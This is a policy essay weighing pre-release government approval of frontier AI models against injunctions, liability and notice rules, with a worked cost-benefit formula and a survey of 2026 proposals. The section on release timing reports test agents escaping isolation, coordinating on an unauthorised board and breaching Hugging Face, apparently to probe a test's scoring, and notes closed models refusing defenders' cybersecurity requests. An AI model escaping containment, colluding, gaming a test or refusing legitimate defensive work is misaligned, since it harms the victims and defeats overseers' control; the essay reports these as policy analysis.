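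## Should governments require approval before release?

Pre-approval is the most exposed of the four designs to a free-speech challenge and the only one that routinely delays harmless models. Its supporters therefore need to show that it would stop dangerous releases that court orders would not, and that stopping them is worth the delay.

### Arguments for approval

In 1937 an American drug company began selling a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval regime for AI based mainly on aircraft certification, recounts that the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the drug. More than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence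 of safety before selling a new drug.

An AI regulator would be in a worse position than those inspectors, because it can't retrieve a model's weights after the developer publishes them. Weights can leak even from a limited release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses this example in an early case for considering licences. The paper adds that a model can have dangerous abilities that nobody notices before release, and that users keep finding ways around safeguards.

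This argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw. Anthropic switched off two such models in one evening in June. Withdrawal doesn't undo past attacks, but it limits how long a mistake can do damage.

Supporters also argue that a developer collects the profit from a release but would not bear the full cost of a disaster. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and that insurance and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards. The piece calls on Congress to create a licensing system before Anthropic sells shares to the public, at a reported valuation near $2 trillion. It also cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel most of it, which would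 make any pause expensive.

Opponents would rather rely on lawsuits. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, argues that liability and reputation already give developers good reasons to be careful. It cites Anthropic's decision in April to keep its Mythos model from the public and give it to a small group of companies for defensive work. A company worth $2 trillion could pay for a very large accident, but a smaller developer could not, and victims of an attack would have trouble proving that the model, and not the attacker, was responsible. Liability works best for harms that happen often enough for courts and insurers to learn from them.

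The last argument for approval is that a developer that can't sell its model until it satisfies the regulator has a strong reason to run good tests and hand over the results. Under an injunction law, an alarming result mainly helps the government's lawyers, so the developer has a reason not to test too thoroughly. The antifreeze case also shows how little testing can be needed to find a danger early, since one toxicity test would have been enough.

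However, some evidence about a model comes only from its use. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that users have repeatedly found abilities and faults that developers missed, and quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a company has to give a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. A regulator could therefore approve a release in stages, starting with a few thousand customers, though most people would still have to wait longer for the model.

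Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other kinds of regulation seem inadequate. They did not recommend it for the models of 2023, and they warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules.

### Whether a model is enough like a drug

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the comparison with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on experiments. They conclude that it would fit frontier AI badly if Congress simply copied it from drug law, for four reasons:

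- It is hard to define the product that needs approval.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms.
- The risks may spread from one user or system to others.
- Many different companies and people help to build, adapt and use a model.

The FDA approves a particular pill made in a particular way. With Model X, it isn't obvious whether a regulator would be approving the weights, the weights plus the filters, or the service that another company builds on top of them. If a customer connects Model X to laboratory equipment, the developer may not know that the riskiest version exists.

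Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval altogether. They think that regulators could learn from lighter forms of AI regulation, and that better tests could solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* is more optimistic, arguing that frontier models suit approval because only a few companies can afford to develop them and those companies do so in similar stages. But it too lists reliable experiments among the main unsolved challenges.

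Approval depends on good tests more than its supporters tend to admit. Suppose a regulator can't tell dangerous models from harmless ones and refuses half of all applications. It will block about half of the dangerous models, but also about half of the harmless ones. To do better, it needs tests that can distinguish the two.

### Arguments against approval

Castro (2026), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that pre-approval would cause delays. He notes that developers often produce new models within months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The comparison is extreme, since the 2024 Senate bill would have given officials 90 days to make a first decision.

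Even 90 days is long in this industry. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on an index of capability has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A competitor could therefore overtake a model before its 90-day review ended. If every American developer had to wait equally long, though, none would lose ground to the others, but their customers would still get each improvement three months late, and foreign developers would gain on all of them.

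Critics also doubt that officials know enough to assess models. Lyons argues that if developers with full access to their own models can't predict or eliminate their errors, the government can't certify that a model is safe. Anderljung and colleagues worry that a regulator without enough expertise will depend on the companies it regulates and end up serving them. To prevent this, they suggest hiring more specialists and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. The other designs also require expertise, because an official who can't assess a model can't persuade a judge to stop it. But under pre-approval, a model stays off the market if officials can't assess it.

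Requiring approval could protect the largest companies from competition. Lyons recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, and suggests that established companies can afford licences more easily than start-ups can. But a threshold based on training compute would exempt most start-ups, and applying would cost little compared with training a frontier model. Delay is a more serious problem for a new company with only one model, because it earns nothing while officials review that model, whereas OpenAI would still have income from its older ones.

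People who otherwise disagree about AI policy have worried about political misuse of approval powers. Castro asks readers to imagine the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if the government could also have held up all the company's commercial releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, writes that any choke point will become a political tool for the next administration. The Center for American Progress, on the left, imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

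A supporter of approval can answer that officials held up releases in June 2026 without any approval law, and that a statute with published criteria and court review would at least constrain them. This is a good argument for having a statute, but not necessarily for making approval the default. Under an injunction law, an official who wants to hurt a company has to file a lawsuit and defend it, while pre-approval would let him hold up a release just by not acting on the application.

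The last objection is that American rules can't stop foreign models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months as of October. The same page describes a case that a US approval law could not have prevented. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

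Restrictions can also lead customers to switch to foreign models. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that between May and June, use of the top American companies' models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, rose by two-thirds, while use of the top Chinese companies' models tripled. It attributes some of the shift to unpredictable American decisions about access. Price must explain much of it, since on one set of tasks the best DeepSeek model cost $0.04 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75.

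Still, a gap of several months is useful. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. If officials had blocked Model X, companies that make DNA to order could have used those months to improve their screening for dangerous sequences. But the gap is shrinking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

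### When would approval be worth the delay?

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Compare a law that requires approval for every release with one that only lets the government seek an injunction. Let *p* be the chance that a release is dangerous, *r* the share of dangerous releases that approval would catch, and *q* the share that an injunction would catch. *H* is the harm from a dangerous release, and *D* is the extra cost of delay per release. Approval is better when

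*p* × (*r* − *q*) × *H* > *D*.

The left side is the average harm that approval prevents beyond what an injunction would. An approval law delays every model, so *p* describes the average release rather than a model like Model X that an evaluator has already reported.

Take some invented numbers. One release in 100 is dangerous. Approval catches 80 percent of these and an injunction catches 50 percent. A dangerous release does $100 billion in harm. Approval takes 60 days longer than an injunction law would, and each day costs the developer and its customers $20 million. (The largest developers earn more than that in a day, but customers can keep using the previous model, so they lose only the improvement.)

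Approval would prevent an extra 0.01 × 0.3 × $100 billion, or $300 million, in harm per release. The delay would cost 60 × $20 million, or $1.2 billion. On these numbers, approval costs four times what it saves, and it would break even only if a dangerous release did $400 billion in harm.

The table shows the extra harm prevented for other values of *p* and *H*, with everything else unchanged. The largest harm is equivalent to roughly 100,000 deaths, based on the value the US Department of Transportation uses for preventing one death.

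| Chance that a release is dangerous | $1 billion in harm | $100 billion in harm | $1.4 trillion in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $0.3 million | $30 million | $420 million |
| 1 percent | $3 million | $300 million | $4.2 billion |
| 5 percent | $15 million | $1.5 billion | $21 billion |

Approval is worth its $1.2 billion cost in three of the nine cases, all of which involve either a very large harm or a high chance of danger. For a harm of $1 billion, which the pending bills treat as catastrophic, approval would cost more than it saved even if every release were dangerous. The bills' threshold may be sensible for deciding what a developer must report, but it is much too low to justify making every developer wait for approval.

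The gap between *r* and *q* depends on the type of release. If a developer can publish weights before the government gets to court, injunctions might stop only 20 percent of dangerous releases, and the break-even harm falls to $200 billion. A judge can still shut down a hosted service after launch, so injunctions might stop 70 percent of dangerous releases, which would raise the break-even harm to $1.2 trillion. If half of the harm would happen anyway because a foreign rival's open-weight model soon offers the same help, the break-even harm in the original example doubles to $800 billion.

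The formula leaves out some effects. Approval might make developers build better safeguards, which would lower *p*. It would also keep some harmless models off the market permanently, and an administration could use it against its enemies. A full estimate of *D* would have to include both. People who think AI could kill everyone would set *H* so high that the formula would favor approval at almost any value of *p*. People who disagree about that risk will rarely persuade each other by arguing about administrative procedure.

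### Is release the wrong moment to check?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capabilities broke into Hugging Face. Some of them ran on models that OpenAI had not released. METR, which evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had intended to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. Instead, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

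Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

A rule requiring approval for release would not have prevented this attack, which began during a test of models that OpenAI had not asked to release. It might have made such a breach more likely. A developer waiting 90 days for a decision keeps the model in-house for 90 more days, and an approval agency would demand more tests like this one. Unless the law also set standards for containing agents during tests, it would give them more chances to escape.

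A check at release still has some use despite this objection. A terrorist can't use Model X before its release unless he steals it. The breach shows that a release rule covers misuse by customers much better than accidents inside the company. Anderljung and colleagues similarly wrote in 2023 that licensing deployment alone may be inadequate, because companies use models internally first and thieves can steal them before release.

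One response is to require developers to get permission before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes. The application would describe the model, its training schedule, its expected abilities, and the developer's security measures. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on the requirements for release and on experiments to test each one. Even so, the proposal counts unauthorised internal use as one of the hardest enforcement problems.

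*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing controls more gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a planned run is safe enough, as operators of nuclear plants do, and eventually they might need approval for particular runs. It argues that this would add little work because companies already assess risks before such expensive projects. But before training, officials would have only a forecast of what the model could do, which is weaker evidence than they would have at release.

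Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers as companies, rather than regulating individual models or their uses. Such a law could require developers to test dangerous capabilities only on networks that the agents can't leave, whether or not they plan to release the model. That requirement would have addressed the Hugging Face breach more directly than either kind of approval. An emergency order would have come too late, because the attack lasted three days and OpenAI identified its source a week afterwards.

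Restricting models can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help against the attack, but their safeguards made them refuse, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A regulator that approved models on condition that they refuse cybersecurity requests would need an exception for people defending their own systems.

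### Mixed designs

Many of the benefits of approval come from ensuring that officials hear about a release in time, and a notice rule can do that at lower cost. In the example above, suppose a developer must give 30 days' notice and the government can use that time to go to court. If this raises the share of dangerous releases that an injunction catches from 50 to 70 percent, it prevents another $200 million in harm per release, enough to offset the cost of ten days of delay. If the notice period runs while the developer is still preparing its launch, the delay may be close to zero.

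The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would add an NSA review of up to 60 days. At $20 million a day, a full 60-day delay would cost as much as approval does in the example, though the cost would fall if a developer could submit a nearly finished model. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can't do the reviews because they lack the capacity and the security clearances, MeriTalk reports. His bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses the deadline, so the review will only work if the NSA has enough staff to finish on time.

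Governments could instead require approval only for models that look dangerous. Every developer would file a notice with an evaluator's report, and only those whose models crossed a published threshold, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, would have to wait for permission. If evaluators flagged one release in five and caught every dangerous one, a flagged model would have a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 percent for all releases. Requiring approval would then break even if a dangerous model would cause $80 billion in harm, instead of $400 billion. Evaluators would certainly miss some dangers, so the government would still need the power to act against models they had passed.

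Congress could also require approval only for publishing weights, since an injunction is most likely to fail there. This would burden only the companies that share their models, while foreign open-weight models could still be downloaded. It would also take the most capable American models away from independent researchers and from companies in Hugging Face's position.

The least demanding option needs no new law. According to the James Madison Institute, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed that developers give CAISI, the government's testing centre, access to models with significant new abilities a few weeks before release. Officials could then warn the owners of vulnerable systems in time to protect them. But if a developer ignored a serious finding, officials would still have to look for an existing law that applied.

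### Who wants what in 2026

Few people in Washington are asking for a full approval regime. Most proposals would let a developer release a model unless the government blocks it.

| Who | What they propose | Would a developer need permission to release? |
|---|---|---|
| Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Compulsory federal testing | No, but it would have to take part in the tests |
| Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | NSA review of up to 60 days | In effect yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
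| Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | The ban would allow no release of superintelligence |
| Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | Audits and emergency orders | No |
| Representatives Lieu and Moran | Shutdown orders after an incident | No |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluations and court injunctions | No |
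| White House | Voluntary review | Officially no |
| Center for American Progress | A temporary power to restrict models, with court review | No |
| Center for Data Innovation | Voluntary testing and better cybersecurity | No |

In May, the White House came closer to requiring approval than its later statements suggest. National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which advanced systems would have to be "proven safe" before release, and compared this to the FDA's review of drugs. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes it as a possible clearance requirement for certain frontier models. Castro recounts that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then played the idea down, saying the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers. The order President Trump signed in June expressly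 rejected mandatory licensing.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that by September Trump was calling the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued in July that the US shouldn't slow development with excessive regulation because of competition from China, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The administration has still used its own case-by-case veto.

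Developers have also changed their positions. *Certified Safe* lists Altman and Amodei among the public supporters of approval regulation in 2023. By June 2026 Altman was objecting to customer-by-customer approval as a long-term arrangement. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block unacceptable risks, a strong power that still requires the government to act first. In September Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with Amodei's call for slower development, which does not commit them to supporting required approval before release.

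Many other technology companies are more worried about restrictions on open models. In July the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then published an open letter against restricting open models, and @IT reports that 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI signed the next day.

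Neither Anthropic's draft bill nor the FRONTIER Act would require approval for every release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft the weaker of the two, but called it "more than other frontier labs have done", according to Vanguard. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks, Lau and colleagues report.

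Some members of the next Congress want to go further than the bills from July. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, has proposed a federal process to test and verify models.

Voters may be more open to requiring approval than lawmakers. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of Americans supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the FDA does with drugs, and a later survey that found 70 percent support. Both polls predate the events of 2026. In November's exit polls, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, but pollsters did not ask them what they wanted the government to do about either.
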